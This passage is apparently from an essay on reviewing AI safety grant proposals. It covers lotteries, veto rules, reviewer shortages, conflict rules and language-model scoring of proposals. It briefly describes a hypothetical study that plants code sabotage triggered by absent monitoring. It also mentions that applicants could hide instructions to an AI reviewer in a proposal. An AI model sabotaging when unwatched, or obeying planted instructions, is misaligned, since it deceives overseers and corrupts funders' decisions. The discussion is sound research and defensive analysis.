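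The main argument for a lottery is that the funding line is already arbitrary. Wang cites an Australian study that simulated different sets of reviewers and found that 59% of the 620 funded grants would have lost their funding under some of them. A Swiss team reached a similar conclusion and proposed drawing lots among applications too close to the line to rank. New Zealand's Health Research Council already uses a similar lottery in one of its schemes, where applicants favour it by about two to one.

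Those figures measure only whether researchers accept lotteries. Wang reviews no trial that compares the results of a partial lottery with those of ordinary selection. The closest evidence is Wang's own comparison, in which selecting by average score beat the lottery. But Wang drew from every rejected paper, including the worst, while a real funder would draw only from proposals that had passed a first review. The lottery's disadvantage would probably be much smaller in that narrower group.

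A lottery also gives the funder a fair comparison between winners and losers, because chance alone decides who wins. If the winners achieve much more over the next five years, the grants probably helped. With 15 winners and 20 losers, however, only a very large effect would be detectable, so AI safety funders might have to pool results from several rounds.

Lotteries help unusual research less than their supporters sometimes hope. They remove the last, almost arbitrary choice, which may have gone against an unusual proposal. But a proposal that reviewers dislike enough to reject at the first stage never enters the draw.

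### When a bad project could do harm

Some AI safety projects could leave the world worse off, beyond wasting their grants. Attackers might learn a method from a study of how AI agents break into computer networks, and a clumsy advocacy campaign might turn politicians against regulation. If only one panelist is enthusiastic about a project like these, that may be a warning sign.

Suppose an outstanding project is worth 20 units. The divisive proposal described earlier, with scores of 5, 5, 5, 2 and 1, then has an expected value of 12, compared with 10 for the safe proposal. Suppose also that the reviewer who gave it a 1 believes it would do harm, and that we treat this as a 20% chance of harm. If the harm would be as large as the benefit of one good project (10 units), the divisive proposal's expected value falls to 10, the same as the safe proposal's. If the harm would be five times as large,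 it falls to 2.

A champion rule becomes more dangerous as the number of reviewers grows. Suppose each reviewer independently has a 10% chance of mistakenly championing a harmful project. The chance that at least one will champion it is 41% with five reviewers and 72% with 12. The chance that a majority of the five will make the same mistake is less than 1%. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

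The simplest form of the S-process has the same weakness. If Ben thought the theory group was dangerous and valued each step at −10, averaging their values would leave the group with no money, but taking turns would still let Ana give it $200,000. SFF has some protection against this because the recommenders discuss their figures and the donors can change the result. Recommenders can also publicly disendorse a grant, and in 2025 SFF marked two recommendations this way. One was a $667,000 grant to Ovelle Bio, which SFF recommended even though at least two recommenders disendorsed it.

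Defenders of the champion rule can reply that a veto also lets one reviewer's mistake decide the outcome. If each of five reviewers has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a good project dangerous, and any one of them can block it, the funder will lose 41% of its good projects. AI safety researchers disagree about what is dangerous, so such mistakes may be common. Most proposals in the field could also do little harm. If a proof can't be completed or an interpretability method finds nothing, the funder has lost some money and the researchers have lost some time.

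The two sides are mostly worried about different kinds of project, so a funder doesn't need a single rule. It could ask reviewers to score a proposal's promise and its potential for harm separately. One strong supporter would be enough to fund a project that could at worst fail, but a specific and plausible account of harm would send the proposal to several more judges, whoever supported it. The funder should ask the reviewer who gave the divisive proposal a 1 to explain the score. If the reviewer thinks the project won't work, the funder can consider how large a success would be. If the concern is that it will work and attackers will use it, the funder should find out whether the reviewer is right before going ahead.

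## Who is qualified to review AI safety proposals

A reviewer of AI safety proposals has to judge whether the method would work, whether the result would reduce the risk it is aimed at, and whether the team is likely to carry out its plan. Few people can do all three well. When a reviewer warns that a project could help attackers, the funder also needs someone who can tell whether the warning is sound, which takes more than technical skill.

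Universities award degrees in technical methods. Grantmakers judge people and plans every day, and Hazell says a good one looks beyond a convincing theory to whether a particular team "is going to pull it off". No degree certifies an understanding of AI risk, so funders go by published papers, reputation or time spent on a safety fellowship, which in effect lets the field's existing members decide who else is qualified to judge it.

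Suppose two researchers ask for $300,000 to train a small language model to sabotage code whenever it detects that nobody is monitoring it. They want to test whether ordinary safety training removes the behaviour or only makes it harder to notice. A strong machine-learning reviewer might give this a 2 out of 5 because the model is far behind the best ones, the training method is standard, and the researchers would be studying a behaviour they created rather than discovering one.

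A strong safety reviewer might give a 5 to a proposal to plant sabotage in a model and test whether retraining removes it. A developer that caught its own model sabotaging code would urgently need to know whether retraining had fixed the problem. Nobody could be sure in a real case, but researchers who planted the sabotage would know exactly what to look for. A machine learning reviewer might have the same facts right and still score the proposal differently, because that reviewer is asking what the field would learn, while the safety reviewer is asking what a developer could do with the answer. Neither may know that the lead researcher abandoned two earlier projects, which a former colleague could have told the funder in five minutes.

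The machine-learning reviewer can also be the one who gives the higher score. A method that makes trained models follow instructions 10% more reliably might impress that reviewer, while the safety reviewer points out that every AI company would pay for it anyway. If the funder averages the scores, this proposal and the earlier one both get 3.5 and look equally mediocre. Separate scores for the method, the importance of the problem and the team would show what each reviewer objected to.

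### How the choice of panel can decide the result

AI safety researchers disagree about which research matters. Some think only mathematical theory will hold up for systems much more capable than today's, and others trust only experiments on existing models. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) points out that in a field with competing schools of thought, a proposal's score may depend heavily on whether it fits the reviewer's beliefs.

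Suppose 60% of qualified reviewers favour experiments, 40% favour theory, and each votes for the kind of work they favour. If the funder picks five reviewers at random, theorists would have a majority, and a given theoretical proposal would win, about 32% of the time. The panels would be even more lopsided if the funder asked each reviewer to recommend the next, since people tend to know others who share their approach.

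Similarly, how much a donor trusted the Freedom Track largely determined their decision on SFF's 2025 recommendation for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Funders can be open about whom they choose as reviewers. The site grantmaking.ai named its three reviewers when it opened its $1 million round, according to *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (2026). Gavin Leech has a doctorate in AI and said he was looking for "weird maybe-cool ideas", among other things. Ryan Kidd runs the MATS training programme. Marcus Abramovitch is a professional trader, poker player and forecaster who has given more than $1.5 million of his own money to charitable causes. Together they cover technical knowledge, the safety field and practical judgement, and naming them let applicants see whose tastes their proposals had to satisfy.

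A funder could also choose reviewers from each school of thought before it sees the proposals, and ask them only how much the work would help if the applicant is right about the danger. A reviewer who doubts the theory behind a proposal can still answer that fairly. The funder would then have to decide how much money to put behind each view of the danger, a decision it should take responsibility for anyway.

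### How few people there are to ask

Hazell estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time workers investigate and recommend AI safety grants worldwide. He calls this a low-confidence estimate that took him 20 minutes in March 2026. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in similar jobs brings the total to perhaps 70 to 90. He expects funders to direct more than $1 billion in 2026, so each of the 30 to 60 would handle at least $17 million to $33 million on average.

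As a recruiter, Hazell has a reason to stress the shortage, but other funders cite the same problem to explain their own limits. FAR.AI says on its *Grantmaking* page that it can consider only researchers nominated by experts because of "limited evaluation capacity", even though Open Philanthropy gave it $12 million for the programme. Nominations spare FAR.AI from reading hundreds of applications, but they exclude good researchers whom no suitable expert knows.

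A shortage of reviewers can also lead a funder to reject good proposals. The blog Astral Codex Ten runs a grant competition open to many fields. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the competition funded 42 of 654 applications. The organisers turned down some great ideas because they couldn't evaluate them in enough depth, and others because of complicated conflicts of interest.

Large public funders also struggle to find reviewers. NSF has trouble recruiting them in small or fast-moving fields, and AI safety is both. At UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, experts turn down nine out of ten requests to review. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) reports this figure but cites only a personal communication, so it may be rough.

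The number of researchers who could review safety proposals is harder to estimate, because there seems to be no dependable count of the field for 2026. Competition for MATS places and Alignment Project grants shows that many people want to do safety research, but newcomers aren't necessarily ready to judge it.

Two rough calculations show what this shortage could mean for a funder. Both use round numbers chosen for illustration.

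- **Reading:** Suppose a funder receives 800 short applications, has two people read each one, and allows 30 minutes per reading. That makes 800 hours of work, or 20 people for a 40-hour week.
- **Conflicts of interest:** Suppose 100 people are qualified to review full proposals. If 40 of them apply for the money and 20 more are close colleagues of the applicants, 40 remain. If the funder needs 300 reviews (three for each of 100 proposals), each of those 40 people has to write 7.5.

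Twenty people would be a third to two-thirds of Hazell's worldwide total. He guesses that he spent a third of his time at Coefficient on work other than making grants. If that is typical, the reading would fill the normal grantmaking hours of about 30 people for a week.

The second calculation assumes that everyone asked says yes. At four hours a review, each of the 40 would spend 30 hours reviewing. If they accepted only one request in ten, as experts reportedly do at UKRI, the funder would have to send 3,000 requests, or 75 to each person. Long before it sent that many, it would have to accept less qualified reviewers, ask for fewer reviews or relax its conflict rules.

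### What strict conflict rules cost

In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), the economist Danielle Li tested whether funders gain or lose by using reviewers whose work is close to the applicant's. She found that NIH reviewers were better informed about projects in their own area but also more biased about them. The benefits of expertise slightly outweighed the harm from bias.

The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) describes Li's finding that committees were better at telling future successes from future failures when they included a reviewer close to the applicant. Li counted a reviewer as close if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work, and she measured a project's quality by the citations it later received. She estimated that excluding close reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around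 3%.

Li found a bias in the applicants' favour, whereas Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers marked down proposals close to their own work. The two results may be compatible. Boudreau's reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals, so they couldn't favour a researcher they admired, and Li's measure identifies reviewers who had already found the applicant's work worth citing.

Three per cent is a modest loss, and some funders might accept it in return for looking fairer to outsiders. Li warns that a "clubby" field can discourage people from entering it. That matters in AI safety, which needs newcomers and where many of the experts are friends. But NIH can usually replace an excluded specialist with another who knows nearly as much. In a field where few people understand a topic, the replacement may know far less, and the loss in quality could be larger than Li's estimate.

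Li's result also doesn't cover every kind of conflict, since citing someone's paper is different from sharing an employer or a grant with them. NSF's rules mostly concern direct ties like the latter, including family, business partnerships, recent collaboration, and doctoral advising. According to NSF's *Potentially Disqualifying Conflicts of Interest*, the agency can also grant a waiver. Li's study is a reason for funders to be wary of seeking only reviewers with no stake in the subject, but it doesn't justify letting people review their business partners.

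*NSB Receives Update on NSF Restructuring and Changes to Merit Review* (Cobb, 2026) reports that in February 2026 NSF's chief management officer said the agency would start tackling its recruitment problem by revising its conflict rules. But the revision that took effect on 3 August seems likely to make recruitment harder. Reviewers could previously sit on a panel considering a proposal from their own institution, as long as they took no part in discussing or deciding on that proposal. NSF now bars them from the whole panel, according to the Biophysical Society (2026). NSF says it wanted the same policy across the agency.

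Suppose 60 academics can judge AI safety proposals, five at each of 12 universities, and a panel will consider proposals from eight of those universities. All 60 could have served under the old rule, but only the 20 at the other four universities can under the new one. A single Berkeley proposal would exclude every reviewer from Berkeley, and NSF would lose their opinions of all the other proposals. NSF could divide the proposals among smaller panels, each with proposals from fewer universities, but it would need more people to run them, and it has lost about a third of its staff.

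Funders in a small field could get some of the benefit of reviewers who know the applicant well without letting them score the proposal. A former collaborator could answer factual questions in writing, such as whether anyone has tried the method before or whether the applicant's earlier code worked, and the funder would record the relationship. The collaborator could still slant the facts, but a false statement about whether the code ran is easier to check than a generous score.

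### Finding more reviewers

Not every reviewer needs every skill. A cryptographer can check a proof about AI systems, and a security engineer can assess a plan to attack one, even if neither has an opinion on catastrophic risk. In the conflict example, the funder could get two of each proposal's three reviews from neighbouring fields and one from a safety specialist, so the 40 available specialists would have to write 2.5 reviews each instead of 7.5.

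Li's estimate suggests that funders can use more distant reviewers without losing much quality. But the distant reviewers in her study still sat on the same NIH committees as the close ones, so their expertise was probably closer to the applicants' subject than a cryptographer's is to alignment. The plan also needs to specify what each reviewer scores. If the cryptographer scores the importance of the problem as well as the proof, the two outsiders can outvote the one person who understands the risk.

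Stanford Impact Labs, which funds social science research, instead uses generalists at the first stage. Academics, practitioners and staff with general knowledge shortlist about 15 of more than 70 letters of interest, and subject experts review only those. Its *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* acknowledges that the generalists often work outside their expertise and interpret the scoring guide differently. This order saves the experts' time, but it would be risky for AI safety because the generalists might reject a strange but important idea before anyone who understood it saw it.

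The National Science Board has also recommended that NSF draw reviewers from a wider range of industry, institutions and regions. For AI safety, industry is the obvious source because much of the relevant knowledge is inside AI companies. But reviewers from those companies are also the most likely to have a stake in whether a project that tests their employer's models goes ahead.

Paying reviewers would cost little compared with the grants. At an assumed £75 an hour, 800 hours of reading would cost £60,000, about 0.2% of the Alignment Project's £27 million. A fee may or may not persuade busy experts to review, but a funder could easily find out by offering one to half of its invitees and comparing how many accept. Higher fees can't quickly increase the number of experts, though, and those who accept will have less time for their own research.

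Training could eventually produce more experts. The Norwegian study suggests that teaching everyone to use the scoring scale in the same way would do little. Newcomers to AI safety probably learn more by writing an assessment, comparing it with an experienced grantmaker's, and finding out a year later what happened to the project. This takes time from experienced grantmakers, who are already in short supply, so a funder that trains reviewers should expect to review fewer proposals at first.

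In its first round, grantmaking.ai made applications mostly public, invited anyone to comment on them, and set aside $100,000 for the best commenters to give away. The earlier post *We're building grantmaking.ai* (2026) describes this as a proving ground where people can show good judgement in public and perhaps become grantmakers. Public comments could also help the three official reviewers, who would each have needed about 97 hours to spend ten minutes on each of the 581 applications. The team aimed to finish within a month of announcing the round.

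The team admits that poor comments could steer money to harmful projects, that public criticism could hurt applicants, and that the system could turn into a popularity contest. One reader of the announcement warned that reviewers might anchor on the first few comments or on famous names. The team replied that it had considered keeping reviewers from seeing one another's scores but decided against it for that round.

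*When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* supports the reader's concern. It describes field experiments in which 369 evaluators from seven universities assessed 97 projects and then saw other people's scores. They were more likely to lower their own score after seeing lower ones than to raise it after seeing higher ones. Whether the other evaluators worked in a similar field made no measurable difference. An early hostile comment on a public site could therefore affect scores more than an early friendly one. As with panel discussions, reviewers could record a score before they see the comments.

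**Applicants can also review one another**, as NSF plans to try. The UK already does this for some applications to its AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to powerful computers. According to *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance* (2026), applicants agree to review up to five other applications within three to four weeks. The number of reviewers therefore grows with the number of applications. If 800 applicants each reviewed five others, every application would get five reviews. At 30 minutes per application, each applicant would spend two and a half hours reviewing.

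Distributed review, in which applicants review each other's proposals, is safer in a big open call than in a small specialist one because applicants gain less by marking down their rivals. If 800 people compete for 60 grants and one of them eliminates all five of the applications they review, that person's chance of winning rises from 7.5% to about 7.55%. In a round with ten applicants and three grants, eliminating five rivals would double it from 30% to 60%.

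If applicants review each other's AI safety proposals, they may not understand the risk that the research is meant to reduce. AISI encouraged people from other fields to apply to the Alignment Project, and many of them would have been poor judges of whether someone else's proposal mattered for alignment. Applicants would also have to show their ideas to competitors. A funder could use applicants' scores on technical quality and have its own experts judge importance.

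Reviewers need to know less when a call for proposals is narrow. If a call asks for any research that makes AI safer, every reviewer has to decide which dangers matter. The funder has already made that decision if the call asks for ways to find a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour) in a publicly available model, and a good machine-learning reviewer can judge most of the rest. Two or three people who understand the risk can help write the call instead of reviewing hundreds of proposals, but if they choose the wrong problem, the reviewers can't correct the mistake. NSF is moving towards what Cobb describes as fewer but broader calls. This may reduce paperwork, but each panel will probably have to compare proposals that have less in common.

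### AI-assisted review

AI could add reviewing capacity faster than any of these remedies, but it is also adding to reviewers' workload. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026) reports that competitive applications to UKRI have nearly doubled since 2017, while the share funded has fallen from 36% to 19%. The increase began before chatbots were common, so AI can't explain all of it, but AI does make applications much easier to write. UKRI has given researchers access to data on up to 2,000 proposals to explore whether AI could also help with reviewing, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*.

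In the largest test so far, Thelwall and colleagues had six language models score 2,267 UKRI proposals from 2023. The best results came from averaging ten scores per proposal from Google's Gemma 3 27B. These averages correlated at 0.19 with individual human reviewers' scores, which correlated at 0.24 with one another. Someone using the model to pick the better of two proposals would agree with the reviewers' average 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

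If the model's errors are unrelated to those of the reviewers, these figures make it about half as useful as an extra reviewer. The average of two reviewers would have a correlation of about 0.62 with what reviewers as a group think of the proposals. Adding the model's score would raise that to 0.66, and adding a third reviewer instead would raise it to 0.70. An agency that has cut its minimum from three reviews to two, as NSF has, could in theory recover half of the loss by adding the model's score.

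The model could plausibly do better than this. It saw only two sections of each application, and UKRI's security rules limited the researchers to models they could run offline. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable. No model could agree perfectly with the reviewers, though, because they disagree so much with each other. Even a perfect predictor of their collective opinion would have a correlation of only about 0.49 with any one of them.

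Other evidence suggests that the models' errors are systematic. Sandström and Thelwall tested several models on 142 Swedish medical fellowship proposals from 1994. The models agreed with one another (0.34 on average) more than with the experts (0.22), so they seem to share biases that the experts don't have. Gemma's scores were also closer to the experts' when it had only the title and summary (0.33) than when it had the full text (0.24), so it may have been responding more to the topic and style than to the argument. A model's biases would affect every proposal in the round, while a human reviewer's affect only a handful.

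Thorne and colleagues planted 42 kinds of flaws, such as inflated budgets and unrealistic timetables, in six real engineering and computing proposals and tested whether a model could find them. The model readily detected when parts of a proposal didn't fit its aims but missed most of the flaws in clarity. It did best when it reviewed one section at a time. Having it play a council of five reviewers, including a "Methodological Sceptic" and a "Cost Analyst", worked no better than asking it once. Experienced reviewers found most of its comments valid but thought it focused more on compliance with the rules than on the proposal's overall merit. Checking compliance this way would save an AI safety funder some work but wouldn't supply the skills the funder is short of.

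Some funders already use AI where a mistake is easier to correct. The Spanish foundation la Caixa uses models to score its proposals and sends the lowest-scoring ones to two experts for a quick look. If both experts agree that a proposal is weak, the foundation rejects it without the usual three detailed reviews. Sandström and Thelwall say this has slightly reduced the number of reviews.

The quick expert check is essential. Suppose a funder with 800 applications let a model reject the lowest-scoring 30%, and the model's scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average, as Gemma's did. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the model would reject about nine of the 60 applications that reviewers would have rated highest. The check would restore most of them. But La Caixa's method saves time only where full reviews are long. If the funder had planned only two short readings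 per application, the check would take as long as the readings it replaced.

AI can also help a funder find reviewers. Stafford (2026) describes a life-sciences funder that has used software since 2020 to match about 1,000 proposals a year with reviewers, with staff checking every match. For more than 80% of proposals, the software suggested at least one reviewer whom staff had also picked. In AI safety, the more valuable suggestions might be people staff would never have thought of, such as a statistician who has solved a similar problem in another field.

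UKRI is paying about £200,000 to test AI in four grant-review roles, according to Knowledge Media Institute's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat*. The AI would filter out weak proposals, act as a third reviewer, summarise the reviewers' opinions, and score single criteria such as originality. UKRI wants to decide on applicant-led proposals within 90 days and to cut processing times by at least half by 2031, partly through automation, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026).

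Many AI safety proposals are about the models of a few companies, so a funder that used one of those models as a reviewer would be relying on the product under study. Some applicants also specialise in manipulating language models and could hide instructions to the reviewing model in a proposal. A funder would need to test its system against this before relying on the scores.

Most public funders don't currently let reviewers use AI to judge proposals. UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment*, as it stood in July 2026, allows assessors to use AI only to polish the language of their reviews, and forbids them to enter any part of an application into AI tools. NSF's *Notice to Research Community* (2023) bans reviewers from uploading proposals to AI tools that the agency has not approved, because NSF can't stop outside companies from storing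 or sharing them. NSF could still approve a secure system of its own.

Australia's two main research funders took different positions on reviewers' use of AI in April 2026. The Australian Research Council (2026) lets assessors use AI only for grammar, spelling, formatting and readability, and will ask them what they used. It treats putting application material into a public chatbot as a serious breach of confidentiality. *Revised policy on use of generative artificial intelligence in grant applications* (2026), from the medical research funder NHMRC, accepts that AI can help reviewers with drafting and summarising, as long as people make the judgements. Summarising is hard to separate from judging, since a reviewer who relies on an AI summary also relies on the model's selection of which parts of the proposal matter.

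Applicants have more freedom to use AI. UKRI lets them use it to develop ideas and hypotheses, and tells assessors not to speculate about whether they did. NIH adopted a stricter policy in July 2025, refusing to fund applications that AI had substantially developed. Researchers quoted in Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* predict that reviewers could soon face so many high-quality submissions that their choices would be "largely arbitrary".

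If AI makes most proposals read well, reviewers will be less able to judge from good writing whether an applicant understands the problem. Funders will have to rely more on references, earlier work and conversation. UKRI already forbids applicants to use generative AI in interviews. Interviewing 100 shortlisted applicants for 20 minutes each would take about 33 hours. The interviewers would need to know enough about both the method and the risk to ask questions the applicants hadn't prepared for.
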